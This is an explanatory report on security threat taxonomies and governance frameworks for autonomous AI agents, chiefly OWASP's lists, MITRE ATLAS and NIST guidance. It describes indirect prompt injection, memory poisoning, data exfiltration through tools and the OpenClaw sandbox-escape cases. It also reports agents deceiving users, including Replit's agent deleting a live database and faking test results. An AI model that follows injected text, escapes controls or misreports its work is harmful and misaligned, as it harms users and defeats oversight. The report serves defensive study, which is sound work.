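# Security threat taxonomies and governance frameworks for autonomous AI agents

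## AI agents and the documents written to secure them

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out through software tools, such as web search, email or a database. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and run office routines, often with little supervision. An agent that goes wrong may send an email, change a record or make a payment, whereas an ordinary chatbot would produce a bad answer. Since early 2025, security organisations and governments have published documents that list the risks of agents and recommend safeguards. Some also cover misleading synthetic content, which is AI-made or AI-altered text, images, audio or video that leads people or systems to believe something false. An agent that checks whether news pictures or identity papers are genuine faces both problems, since the material it judges comes from strangers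 and may be fake or contain text meant to steer the agent.

Most of the documents come from a handful of bodies. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit community that writes free guides to software security. Sotiropoulos (2026), who co-leads its work on agents, says in *Agentic Security* that the work draws on hundreds of contributors. MITRE is an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government and keeps public catalogues of how attackers behave. The Cloud Security Alliance is a non-profit industry association that writes guidance on securing cloud services and, more recently, AI. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, develops measurements and technical standards within the US Department of Commerce. The Five Eyes cyber agencies are the national cyber-defence bodies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom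 and the United States, five countries that share intelligence. The American ones are the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Apostol Vassilev, who leads NIST's work on attacks against AI, also sits on the expert board that reviews OWASP's agent documents, so agreement between NIST and OWASP is weaker evidence than agreement between independent bodies would be.

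### The parts of an agent

There is no agreed definition of an agent, but the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives a usable list of an agent's parts. Suppose a picture editor asks an agent to find out when a photograph of a flood first appeared online and to save a short note with the answer in the desk's shared folder.

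The model at the centre is usually a large language model, a program trained to continue text. It only receives and produces text, so it cannot search the web or save a file by itself. It first receives the system prompt, the instructions in which the developer has written that the agent helps the picture desk, may search the web, may add notes to one folder and must not publish anything. The editor's request comes next.

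The model then writes a plan: run a reverse image search, open the oldest matches, compare the dates, write the note. For the first step, it produces a short structured request that names a tool and the image to look for. Ordinary software around the model, called "scaffolding" in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), runs the search and adds the results to the text. The model reads the longer text and picks its next step, and the loop continues until the note is in the folder.

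Two kinds of protocol standardise this traffic. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), from the AI company Anthropic, sets the format in which agents and tools exchange requests and results. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) does the same for exchanges between agents, so the picture desk's agent could pass the photograph to another that specialises in recognising places. Memory stores information the agent may need again. Short-term memory covers the current session, including the pages opened and the dates found. Long-term memory lasts beyond the session, so the agent might record that a certain website recycles old flood pictures and use that information a month later.

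The last two components on IMDA's list, controls and logging, are there for safety. Controls limit what the agent can see and do, filter its behaviour or make it wait for a person's approval. Logging records the agent's actions so someone can reconstruct them later. IMDA added both to the core components only in version 1.5 of its framework, after feedback from more than 60 companies.

How much harm an agent can do depends on its action-space and its autonomy. IMDA distinguishes the action-space, which is the range of actions the agent's tools and permissions allow, from autonomy, which is how far the agent decides for itself how to proceed. An agent that can only read a shared folder cannot overwrite a colleague's note, however freely it plans. An agent that follows a rigid script has little autonomy, but it may still do great damage if the script ends with a bank transfer. Some recent agents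 operate a computer and browser by clicking and typing as a person would, which gives them a very wide action-space because nobody has to define each tool in advance.

Developers also combine agents. Agents can work in sequence, each taking the previous one's output as its input; a supervisor can call on specialists; or a "swarm" can work at the same time and pass tasks to one another. IMDA notes a security advantage: each specialist can have its own narrow set of permissions. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote with the other Five Eyes cyber agencies, warns that if one agent fully trusts another, whoever compromises the second can reach the first. Narrow permissions therefore help only if the agents don't fully trust each other.

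### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

After the picture desk's agent has opened a few web pages, the text it works from includes words from the developer, the editor and whoever wrote the pages. A page might contain an instruction, in white letters on a white background, for AI systems to report that no earlier copy of the photograph exists. The agent has to read the page to do its job, and the model may then follow the hidden instruction.

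Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is direct when the attacker types it into the system, and indirect when it arrives inside content the agent reads. An attacker who can guess what the agent will read can use indirect injection without having access to the agent.

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a fragment of database code into a web form and a careless program passes it to the database, which runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command beforehand and supply the user's words separately as values, so the database cannot interpret them as a command. Language models have no such separation, according to David C in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber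 Security Centre. A model converts all its input into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Developers can train it to prioritise the system prompt, mark which passages are data, or try to detect attacks before they reach it. These measures add a distinction between instructions and data that the model itself lacks, and David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the problem.

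That argument is based on how the models work, and it doesn't establish how often attacks succeed against a particular product. It does explain why a good filter only lowers the odds of an attack, whereas a parameterised query rules out SQL injection.

In David C's example, a recruiter tells a model to score CVs against a job's requirements, and one candidate hides a sentence in a CV that tells the model to approve it for interview. The harm there is limited to a wrong judgement, but a model with tools can do more damage. Sotiropoulos describes a variant of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant, in which an outsider sends an email with hidden instructions into a company. When an employee later asks Copilot to summarise the thread, Copilot follows the instructions and uses the employee's permissions to send a reply containing earlier messages and attachments out of the company.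 The employee never clicks on anything suspicious.

NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed. They count an injected instruction as an instruction, so an agent that follows one has not gone rogue in the sense that concerns some governments. The distinction affects the remedy, because better-behaved models would address uninstructed actions but might do little about injected instructions.

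### Memory poisoning, confused deputies and least privilege

The effects of an injection can outlast the session in which it happened. Memory poisoning means planting false or hostile information in what an agent stores and later relies on. In an example from OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), an attacker repeats a false pricing rule to a travel-booking agent until the agent stores it as fact. The agent then registers chartered flights as free and accepts bookings without payment. Sotiropoulos describes a similar attack on Google's Gemini, in which planted text led to wrong answers weeks later. By then the attacker is gone, and the person who receives the answer sees no odd-looking web page that might raise suspicion. He also notes that the industry increasingly uses memory to adapt agents without retraining their models, which moves the risk of bad training data from a controlled process into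 daily use.

The confused deputy, an older idea in computer security, is a trusted program that someone tricks into using its access on behalf of a person who lacks it. ASD's ACSC gives the example of a procurement agent with broad rights over finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow can send it carefully worded requests, and the agent then changes contracts and approves payments, which the attacker could not do directly. These actions look routine in the audit log because a trusted agent took them. In conventional software, programmers can usually fix such a flaw by making the program check whose authority it is acting on. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, because the component that can be confused is the one that decides what to do.

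Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its present task needs, which limits what it can misuse if it becomes a confused deputy. An agent that arranges one person's meetings should see only that person's calendar, and ASD's ACSC cites a calendar bot that could read everyone's as a typical design mistake. OWASP points out that least privilege has a limit, because an agent can chain tools in ways nobody foresaw. For example, it could fetch confidential data with one permitted tool and then put the data in an answer that the wrong person can read. A reviewer who checks each permission separately may miss this risk because each one can look modest.

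### Four kinds of document

People often refer to all the publications on agent security as "frameworks", which hides the fact that they do different jobs.

A threat taxonomy names and sorts the ways in which attackers can harm a system or the system can fail. The latest American example is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), whose stated aim is to give later standards and practice guides a common language. The picture desk can learn from a taxonomy that memory poisoning exists, but whether its own agent is vulnerable, and how much that would matter, depends on facts about the desk.

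A threat-modelling method is a procedure for finding and addressing threats to a system. OWASP breaks it into four steps: describe the system, work out how it could fail or be attacked, choose defences, and check whether they were good enough. For the picture desk, the description would list the search tool, the shared folder and the memory, and the possible attacks would include the hidden line on the web page. STRIDE and PASTA are established methods from conventional software security, and the Cloud Security Alliance's MAESTRO extends STRIDE to agents by examining a system layer by layer. OWASP recommends that practitioners pick a method but uses none in its own document. Its stated reasons are that methods can put newcomers off and that MAESTRO also covers many threats that aren't specific to agents.

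A control catalogue lists protective measures, usually numbered so that organisations can select them and auditors can check them. David C ties his advice to one such catalogue, the baseline security requirements for AI that the European standards body ETSI publishes. The labels can also link new advice to existing controls. When NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to limit an agent's access to what its task requires, they cite PR.AA-05, an entry in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. A company that already follows that entry can extend it to its agents.

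A governance framework specifies who must decide, check, record and answer for what a system does. Singapore's framework is the main example written specifically for agents. On the picture desk, such a framework would require a named person to approve the agent's access to the folder, and the same person or another to answer for a false note that reached print.

Most publications combine more than one kind of document. OWASP's taxonomy, for example, lists countermeasures beside each threat. The guidance from ASD's ACSC describes risks and recommends that organisations adopt controls and settle legal accountability. It also advises anyone deploying an agent to carry out threat modelling with up-to-date taxonomies, and names OWASP's work and ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI. That advice implies an order of work. Organisations take candidate threats from a taxonomy, use threat modelling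 to pick out those that apply, choose measures from a catalogue of countermeasures and assign responsibility for them under a governance framework. A threat that is missing from the taxonomy, or filed under a heading nobody consults, can therefore easily be missed in every later step.

### The documents from 2025 to 2026

In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Later NIST titles therefore refer to "SI agents", which are AI agents in the ordinary sense. NIST, NSA and CISA define them as systems that take in information and act autonomously towards a specified goal, and the definition does not require them to be more intelligent than humans.

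- March 2025: NIST published *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), numbered AI 100-2 E2025.
- December 2025: OWASP published version 1.1 of *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations*.
- January 2026: Sotiropoulos presented OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications at NIST. On 12 January NIST asked industry and researchers for information on securing agents, as CADE's *US standards body seeks input on securing AI agent systems* records.
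- 22 January 2026: Singapore issued the first version of its framework, according to the law firm CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*.
- May 2026: the Five Eyes cyber agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. On 20 May IMDA published version 1.5 of the Singapore framework, which it updated on 5 June.
- October 2026: NIST, NSA and CISA published their key practices on incidents.
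- 9 November 2026: NIST released the draft of its new attack taxonomy, SP 2400-102 E2026, for comment until 18 December.
- 9 December 2026: NIST (2026) released a draft SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, the successor to its AI Risk Management Framework 1.0.

MAESTRO and ATLAS complement this list. OWASP's December 2025 text refers to both, and MITRE updates ATLAS as new attacks become known.

All of these documents are voluntary. NIST, NSA and CISA say so explicitly about their ten key practices. CMS describes the Singapore framework as a best-practice guide, and the Five Eyes agencies call their advice recommendations. NIST's taxonomies define terms but create no duties, and OWASP describes its material as general information, not legal advice. An organisation can therefore use one document's vocabulary with another's controls, or ignore them all, unless a law, regulator or customer contract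 requires otherwise.

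## How the OWASP lists sort threats to agents

OWASP has two lists of threats to agents. *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations* describes 17 threats, numbered T1 to T17, for people designing or reviewing a particular system. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications has ten broader entries, numbered ASI01 to ASI10 after the Agentic Security Initiative, the OWASP group that wrote both lists. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, call version 1.1 of the longer list "synchronised" with the Top 10. The lists still divide the subject differently, and some of the same incidents appear under different headings.

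The longer list covers only threats that agents introduce or change. OWASP covers ordinary flaws in web software and language models in its other guides. An organisation that has dealt with all 17 threats may therefore still have other weaknesses, such as a badly protected document database behind its agent.

### Six questions about a customer-service agent

OWASP arranges the 17 threats under six yes-or-no questions, which it calls a decision path. Suppose an online shop runs an agent that reads customers' messages, looks up orders, issues refunds and sends emails. The agent also keeps notes on past cases, passes difficult cases to staff and consults a second agent that checks for fraud.

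OWASP links three threats to agents that work out for themselves the steps towards a goal. The shop's agent does this when it decides whether a complaint calls for a refund, a replacement or an apology. In goal manipulation (T6), an attacker changes what the agent is trying to do. For example, a customer's message might tell it to treat every complaint as a valid refund claim. The change can also be gradual. In one OWASP scenario, the attacker adds small sub-goals that each look reasonable. In misaligned and deceptive behaviour (T7), the agent pursues a goal by harmful or dishonest means, such as marking unanswered complaints as resolved to meet a target for closing them. Repudiation and untraceability (T8) means that the records are too poor to establish what the agent did and why.

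The agent relies on case notes as stored memory, which exposes the shop to memory poisoning (T1). In OWASP's own customer-service scenario, an attacker plants wrong refund rules in memory that several agents share, so agents the attacker never contacted apply them too. The notes could also lead to cascading hallucination (T5), in which a model generates a plausible falsehood and later decisions build on it. For example, the agent might invent a 90-day return period for one customer, save it in the notes and later cite the notes as the shop's policy.

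Does it act through tools? This question brings in six threats, more than any other:

- Tool misuse (T2): an attacker gets the agent to do harm with tools it has permission to use. OWASP describes a customer-service agent that looks up the records of high-value customers and then sends them out through an automated email system.
- Privilege compromise (T3): the agent gains or keeps access it should not have, such as administrator rights that someone granted for troubleshooting and nobody withdrew.
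- Resource overload (T4): an attacker floods the agent with work until it slows down, fails or uses up its quota with an outside service.
- Unexpected code execution (T11): an attacker makes the agent write or run hostile code. This would matter if the shop let its agent write scripts to search the sales data.
- Insecure protocol abuse (T16): an attacker exploits weaknesses in protocols such as MCP or A2A, for example by giving a tool a misleading description that leads the agent to send it private data.
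- Supply chain compromise (T17): a model, plugin, prompt template or update is already hostile when the shop installs it.

OWASP asks whether the agent relies on authentication, which means verifying identities. The only threat under this question is identity spoofing (T9), in which someone poses as a customer, an employee or the agent itself. This category includes theft of the agent's own long-lasting identity. For example, an attacker who finds the agent's access key in badly configured cloud storage can call the shop's systems directly, bypassing the conversation and any safeguards on it.

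Two threats apply when the agent relies on people. The shop's staff review difficult cases, and an attacker can send them so many that they stop reading carefully (T10, overwhelming the human in the loop). Human manipulation (T15) exploits people's trust in the agent. For example, a hijacked assistant shows an employee false bank details for a supplier, and the employee makes the payment.

Three threats apply if the agent works with other agents. Communication poisoning (T12) would put false information into the messages between the customer-service agent and the fraud checker. A rogue agent (T13) is a hostile or compromised member of the system. In human attacks on multi-agent systems (T14), a person exploits the way agents delegate to and trust one another. OWASP gives the example of an attacker who passes a request back and forth between two agents until the system treats it as already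 checked and grants it.

The shop answers yes to all six questions and ends up with all 17 threats, so the questions rule nothing out. They should rule out more for a simpler system, but a "no" doesn't reliably rule out the threats listed under that question, so the questions work better as a reminder of threats to consider than as a filter. An agent without long-term memory can still suffer memory poisoning, because OWASP's definition includes short-term memory. Hallucinations can build up within one session when an agent reviews its own work. Poor record-keeping appears under the planning question, though an agent that follows a fixed script can also have bad logs.

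OWASP narrows the list in its worked examples. It finds 11 relevant threats for an office assistant with access to email and files, ten for an agent that monitors home security cameras and nine for one that processes expense claims. Six appear in all three: memory poisoning, tool misuse, privilege compromise, goal manipulation, misaligned behaviour and untraceability. None of the examples includes human attacks on multi-agent systems. OWASP invented the examples, so the counts don't show how often these threats occur, but the six shared threats are a sensible place to start.

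### The ten entries of the Top 10

OWASP (2025) published the Top 10 on 9 December 2025 as a starting point for people who build, defend or make decisions about agents. The definitions below draw on Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*, which briefly describes each entry, and *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the minimum evidence needed to file a real incident under each one. Members of Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, helped review the OWASP list. The last column matches the 17 threats to the ten entries by their definitions, so some placements are a matter of judgement.

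| Entry | Plain definition | Matching threats |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker's instructions or content change what the agent is trying to do or how it goes about it | T6 |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely, within the permissions it has | T2 |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Someone exploits the agent's credentials, inherited permissions or delegated authority | T3, T9, most of T14 |
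| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A third-party tool, plugin, model, data set or update is hostile or altered | T17, part of T16 |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Code or commands run where they should not be able to run | T11 |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Someone corrupts stored information that later influences the agent | T1, part of T5 |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Someone forges, intercepts or alters messages between agents | T12, most of T16 |
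| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads to other agents, sessions or workflows | Most of T5 |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person relies too much on wrong or deceptive output and takes or approves a harmful action | T15, part of T10 |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | An agent acts harmfully or deceptively outside its intended role | T7, T13 |
| No entry of its own | | T4, T8 |

Sotiropoulos and colleagues present the ten risks as ones that early users of agents have already met. They name a real case for six of them, including EchoLeak for goal hijack and the attack on Gemini's memory for memory poisoning. They describe identity abuse, insecure communication, cascading failures and trust exploitation without naming a case. Early users may well have met these four too, but the launch article gives less evidence of it.

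### What the shorter list merges and loses

Memory poisoning, code execution and supply chain compromise pass almost unchanged from the longer list to the shorter one. Tool misuse becomes broader. In the longer list (T2) it requires an attacker, whereas under the rule that Kumar and colleagues apply to the shorter list (ASI02), the agent need only use a legitimate tool unsafely. An agent that misunderstands a vague request and refunds the wrong hundred customers therefore belongs under ASI02 but not strictly under T2. Cascading failures are also broader than cascading hallucinations because any fault can spread, though Straiker's *OWASP Just Released Its First Top 10 for Agentic AI* uses a hallucination that passes from agent to agent as its example.

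The merger inside "rogue agents" is more troublesome. It combines an agent that goes wrong by itself (T7) with one that an attacker has compromised or smuggled in (T13). The two need different remedies, just as uninstructed actions and injected instructions do. Checking the identity of every agent that joins the shop's system would keep out an impostor but would not stop the shop's own agent from closing complaints dishonestly. "Identity and privilege abuse" similarly combines having too much access with pretending to be someone else. The shop would cut permissions to limit excess access and check credentials to stop impostors, so it needs to consider both problems under that one heading.

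Two threats, resource overload and untraceability, have no entry in the Top 10. Resource overload can fall under tool misuse if the attacker uses up a tool's quota, or under cascading failures if the breakdown spreads, but a plain flood of requests fits neither. OWASP's separate list for language-model applications covers it as "unbounded consumption". Untraceability has no entry because it is a weakness in record-keeping, not an attack or a malfunction, and the Top 10 addresses it through a general principle instead. The Top 10 only partly covers the threat of overwhelming human reviewers. ASI09 concerns people who believe an agent too readily, but a tired reviewer facing a thousand refund requests may approve them without believing the agent.

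*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a separate study that presents a system of guardrails for agents, gives some support to this reading. It checks its own list of risks against both OWASP lists and counts eight of the 17 threats (47%) and six of the ten entries (60%) as covered. Seven of the eight threats correspond to the six entries in the way the table suggests, with privilege compromise and identity spoofing sharing one entry. The eighth, resource overload, has no counterpart. Because the same set of risks scores differently on the two lists, buyers have reason to be wary of any product that advertises its "OWASP coverage" as a percentage.

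Neither list covers every threat to agents. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) finds OWASP's agent guidance strongest on memory poisoning, tool supply chains, communication between agents and the protection of approval steps. It finds gaps in the guidance's coverage of attacks on the processors that run the models and of threats to agents that keep learning from rewards while in use.

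### Least agency and strong observability

Two principles run through the Top 10, least agency and strong observability. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes least agency as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. ThreatLocker, a security vendor, describes it as avoiding unnecessary autonomy, particularly where agentic behaviour adds no value. Under TechRepublic's version, the shop would ask how much its agent may decide alone, and under ThreatLocker's it would also ask whether the job needs an agent at all. For example, ordinary software can look up a customer's parcel in a database without showing the customer's text to a model.

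Companies also use the term "least agency" more loosely. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for heads of security, describes it as granting "the narrowest capability that still completes the task". That is hard to tell apart from least privilege, but the difference is useful. In Singapore's framework's terms, least privilege limits an agent's action-space, while least agency also limits its autonomy. Least privilege would let the shop's agent issue refunds but not change prices. To apply least agency, the shop might also take the refund decision away from the model, so that a fixed rule checks the order's date and amount and the agent only explains the result. An attacker who convinces that agent that a refund is due still gets no money.

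The drawback is that the shop bought an agent to handle cases that fixed rules handle badly. Neither account says how to measure the autonomy a task needs, so the principle mostly means that whoever wants the agent to decide something has to explain why.

Strong observability means recording enough of what an agent does, and why, for someone else to notice trouble and reconstruct what happened. Anthropic suggests checking whether a company can tell the agent's actions from the user's, and whether the records reach the system where its security staff collect and search logs. Many agents fail the first check because they inherit a person's credentials, which TechRepublic notes makes actions hard to attribute. If the shop's agent logs in as an employee, the records show that employee issuing the refunds.

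Untraceability (T8) reappears in the Top 10 here, but less visibly, so someone who works through the ten entries one by one could finish without asking about logs. Good records help limit the damage from later fraudulent refunds but don't prevent the first one.

### One event under several headings

The headings overlap, as OWASP partly acknowledges. Its definition of goal manipulation (T6) gives agent hijacking as a common method and refers to tool misuse (T2), which also includes hijacking. Its threat model for the office assistant lists much the same attack under three headings. Under tool misuse, a hidden instruction in an email makes the assistant search for private data and send it out in a calendar invitation. Under goal manipulation, hidden instructions in the inbox make it send data out instead of summarising the user's email. Under deceptive behaviour (T7), the assistant leaks the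 data but also delivers the summary, so the user notices nothing.

The OWASP headings cover different parts of an event. Goal manipulation describes what the attacker changed, tool misuse describes how the harm came about, deception describes what the user saw, and untraceability describes why nobody could later work out what had happened. A single attack can easily fit all four.

Cascading hallucination (T5) and deceptive behaviour (T7) are harder to separate because they differ in their cause. OWASP says that deceptive behaviour comes from the agent's reasoning and not merely from random error, but acknowledges "some overlap" between the two. Suppose the shop's agent tells a customer that a refund has gone through when it has not. This is a cascading hallucination if the agent misread a reply from the payment system and the error spread into its notes, but deceptive behaviour if the agent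 reported success because its instructions reward closed cases. OWASP also defines T7 in two different ways. Its summary table describes behaviour that arises "without direct malicious input", while its longer description begins with attackers who exploit prompt injection. Under the longer description, T7 also overlaps with goal manipulation.

The documents also classify real incidents differently. Someone planted a prompt in the code of Amazon's Q programming agent that told it to wipe the user's system, and Amazon unknowingly published it in an update, though the prompt failed to work as intended. The 17-threat document lists this case under supply chain compromise, while Sotiropoulos and colleagues use it to illustrate tool misuse. Both are reasonable, since the prompt arrived through an update and would have done its damage with the agent's own tools. The 17-threat document also puts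 Replit's programming agent, which deleted a live database and produced false test results to hide the failure, under supply chain compromise, while the launch article puts it under rogue agents. The supply chain label is hard to defend here, because OWASP's account of the causes lists poor separation between test and live systems, tools without isolation and unchecked prompts, but no tampered component.

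Most records in Kumar and colleagues' registry have more than one label. The registry holds 487 public records of agent failures, attacks and demonstrations, of which 451 fall within the scope of the Top 10. Of those 451, 350 have more than one label, and the average is 2.14 (964 labels in total). The labelling method partly explains this, because written rules added labels to those a curator had already given, and the second reviewer could see the existing labels. The researchers' employer also sells security products for agents. The researchers don't rank risks by label count, and such a ranking would mean little with this much overlap.

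### Whether the overlap matters when choosing controls

Overlap between headings does little harm as long as defenders follow an attack from beginning to end instead of stopping at one heading.

A fraudster's message might convince the shop's agent that damaged goods always get a double refund. The agent pays out, saves the rule in its notes and sends staff so many similar cases that they begin approving them unread. If the shop classifies this as goal manipulation, it may buy a filter for incoming messages, which will miss some attacks. If it chooses tool misuse, it would make the refund tool reject any payment larger than the original order. The memory poisoning label suggests checking where stored rules come from, and the label for overwhelmed reviewers suggests limiting how many cases reach one person. The refund limit is probably the best single measure, because it works whether the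 agent was hijacked, mistaken or dishonest, and the shop doesn't have to settle on the right label first.

The label matters more when a control acts on the cause of a false statement. OWASP recommends countering cascading hallucinations by checking an agent's statements against several sources, and deceptive behaviour by training models to refuse harmful tasks. That training won't correct an agent that is honestly mistaken about a return period. Checking the agent's claim that a refund went through against the payment record would catch both an error and a lie, so it is a good choice when the cause is uncertain.

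OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications included a single entry called "excessive agency". According to *The OWASP Agentic Top 10, explained*, by the software vendor Speakeasy, the Top 10 splits that entry into goal hijack, tool misuse, unexpected code execution and rogue agents because each needs a different kind of enforcement. This reasoning is convincing for code execution, where the main remedy is to run the code in isolation. It is less convincing for separating goal hijack from tool misuse, since limiting a tool is often the most dependable protection against a hijacked goal.

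The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) calls the Top 10 a practical guide but finds it narrow, short on detail about how attacks actually appear, and difficult to turn into controls. Cisco was presenting its own framework, and one of its directors, Hyrum Anderson, was more positive about the list. He had served on its review board, and OWASP (2025) quoted him in its announcement calling the list "thoroughly validated". The complaint about attacks is still fair, and it partly applies to the longer list. Most of OWASP's scenarios go from the attacker's idea to the damage in a sentence or two, but a defender who wants to interrupt an attack halfway needs to know the steps in between.

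## Catalogues of attacker steps from MITRE and NIST

MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) describes the attacker steps that OWASP's scenarios mostly skip. It sorts attacks by tactics, the attacker's aims along the way, such as stealing passwords or staying undetected. Under each tactic it lists techniques for achieving that aim, and it divides some of them into sub-techniques. It links mitigations (defensive measures) to the techniques they counter, and its case studies show how techniques combine in a particular attack.

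In OWASP's office-assistant example, a hidden instruction in an email makes the assistant send private data out in a calendar invitation. OWASP lists much the same attack under three headings, whereas ATLAS breaks it into a sequence of tactics. The hidden text takes effect through indirect prompt injection (execution). The assistant then searches for the private data (collection) and sends it out in the invitation (exfiltration, or data theft). A company that misses the hidden text can still stop the attack later, for example by making the assistant ask before inviting anyone from outside.

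### What an ATLAS entry contains

MITRE (2026) publishes the catalogue as a data file that security software can read. Version 2026.07 contains 16 tactics, including reconnaissance (gathering information about the target) and impact (disrupting, manipulating or destroying the target). Each technique has a number, a description, a list of platforms and a maturity grade. The platforms include predictive AI (systems that classify or score things), generative AI, agentic AI and "enterprise". A bank that uses AI only to score loan applications could ignore techniques labelled only as agentic AI.

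The maturity grade records how much evidence there is that a technique works. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced three grades:

- Feasible: the technique has worked in research.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a security exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system that uses AI.
- Realized: a real attacker has used it in an incident.

A technique needs only one real incident to get the top grade, and the grades don't measure how often attackers use it or how much damage it does. MITRE also grades sub-techniques separately, so collecting an organisation's publicly available AI materials is "realized", but the sub-technique of collecting its data sets is only "demonstrated". *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that users can now filter the catalogue by grade to separate emerging threats from mature ones. But anyone who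 looks only at realized techniques will miss attacks on agents that criminals have not yet tried or that victims have not reported.

### Growth and the techniques for agents

ATLAS had 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies when MITRE (2021) launched the ATLAS website. By autumn 2025 it had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies. ThreatConnect, a threat intelligence software vendor, counts 97 techniques and 58 sub-techniques in version 5.5.0, released in 2026. MITRE has since moved to monthly updates, so the current total is probably higher. ATLAS still has 16 tactics, the same number as at launch.

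Some of this growth reflects more work on the catalogue rather than more attacks. According to Cunningham and Dotter, a MITRE project involving 16 companies, including Microsoft and JPMorganChase, had helped develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, over ten mitigations and over 20 case studies by April 2026.

The first large set for agents arrived in autumn 2025. Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, worked with MITRE on 14 techniques and sub-techniques, drawing on its own open-source list of attacks. It knows the subject well, and it also benefits when buyers worry about agents. The additions cover five kinds of step:

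- Context poisoning changes what an agent does by altering the material its model works from. The "memory" version carries over into later sessions, much like OWASP's memory poisoning. The "thread" version lasts for one conversation, which may itself run over several sessions.
- Changes to agent configuration alter the files that govern how an agent runs. Such a change outlasts any single agent and affects every agent that shares the file.
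- Discovery means finding out which data and tools an agent can reach and what sets it off. An incoming email may be enough to start an agent without anybody asking it to do anything.
- Credential theft takes passwords or access keys from an agent's configuration, or from internal documents in a database that the agent searches.
- Data theft through tool calls first has the agent fetch private information, then hides it in a seemingly legitimate action, such as an email or an update to a customer's record.

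None of OWASP's 17 threats covers discovery as such, probably because finding out what an agent can do causes no harm by itself. But discovery may be the earliest warning a defender gets. If a stranger asks the online shop's customer-service agent to list its tools, the shop has reason to check that stranger's next messages.

In the same release, MITRE renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" as "AI Agent Tool Invocation". The new name fits agents better because an attacker can often succeed just by getting the agent to call a tool that has no flaw. The next expansion, which Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* dates to November 2025, raised the number of tactics from 15 to 16. The newest tactic in MITRE's file is lateral movement, in which an attacker goes from one compromised system to others. MITRE notes there that agents are valuable targets because they commonly have more permissions than an ordinary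 user's account.

### The OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people can connect to WhatsApp, Telegram and other messaging services. Users extend it with "skills", add-ons that other people write and share through an online marketplace. On 9 February 2026 MITRE (2026) published an investigation of four cases from the preceding weeks:

- 25 January: a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the public internet. The configuration file held credentials for connected applications, and requests typed into the chat led to full control of the container, the closed-off environment in which the agent ran.
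- 26 January: researchers hid a hostile prompt in a skill and placed it on the marketplace. They also exploited weaknesses that made the skill seem trustworthy, and MITRE puts its downloads at more than 4,000 within an hour.
- 1 February: a researcher showed that one click on a malicious link could switch off the agent's requests for confirmation, break out of its protected environment and take over the computer.
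- 3 February: researchers at the security company HiddenLayer used a web page to inject instructions that imitated the agent's own control signals. The agent then stored further instructions that let an outsider keep sending it commands.

Researchers found or staged all four, so the cases establish what an attacker could have done to OpenClaw and not what criminals were doing. MITRE matched the steps to ATLAS techniques and named the weakness behind each. The main entries are these:

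| Tactic | Technique | Weakness in OpenClaw | Mitigation MITRE listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Prompt injection | The agent follows instructions in search results, messages and skills | Filters; limits on tool use when the agent handles untrusted data |
| Persistence | Context poisoning | Memory stores web text, users' commands and skills' output alike, with no trust level or expiry date | Protected memory, logging, separated components, narrower permissions |
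| Privilege escalation | Escape to host | Hostile content can make commands run outside the container | Still under investigation |
| Defense evasion | Modify agent configuration | Hostile content can disable the agent's security features | Still under investigation |
| Credential access | Credentials from tools or configuration | One agent has files, credentials and network access with no boundary between them | Narrower permissions |
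| Exfiltration | Data theft through a tool | The agent can send data out without approval | Human approval, filters, limits on tool use |

MITRE then drew the attacks as a graph to see which steps recurred. The three that stood out were prompt injection, calls to the agent's tools and changes to its configuration. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) calls such steps "chokepoint" techniques. If several attack routes pass through the same step, a defence at that step blocks them all. When the report came out, MITRE had no mitigation for configuration changes.

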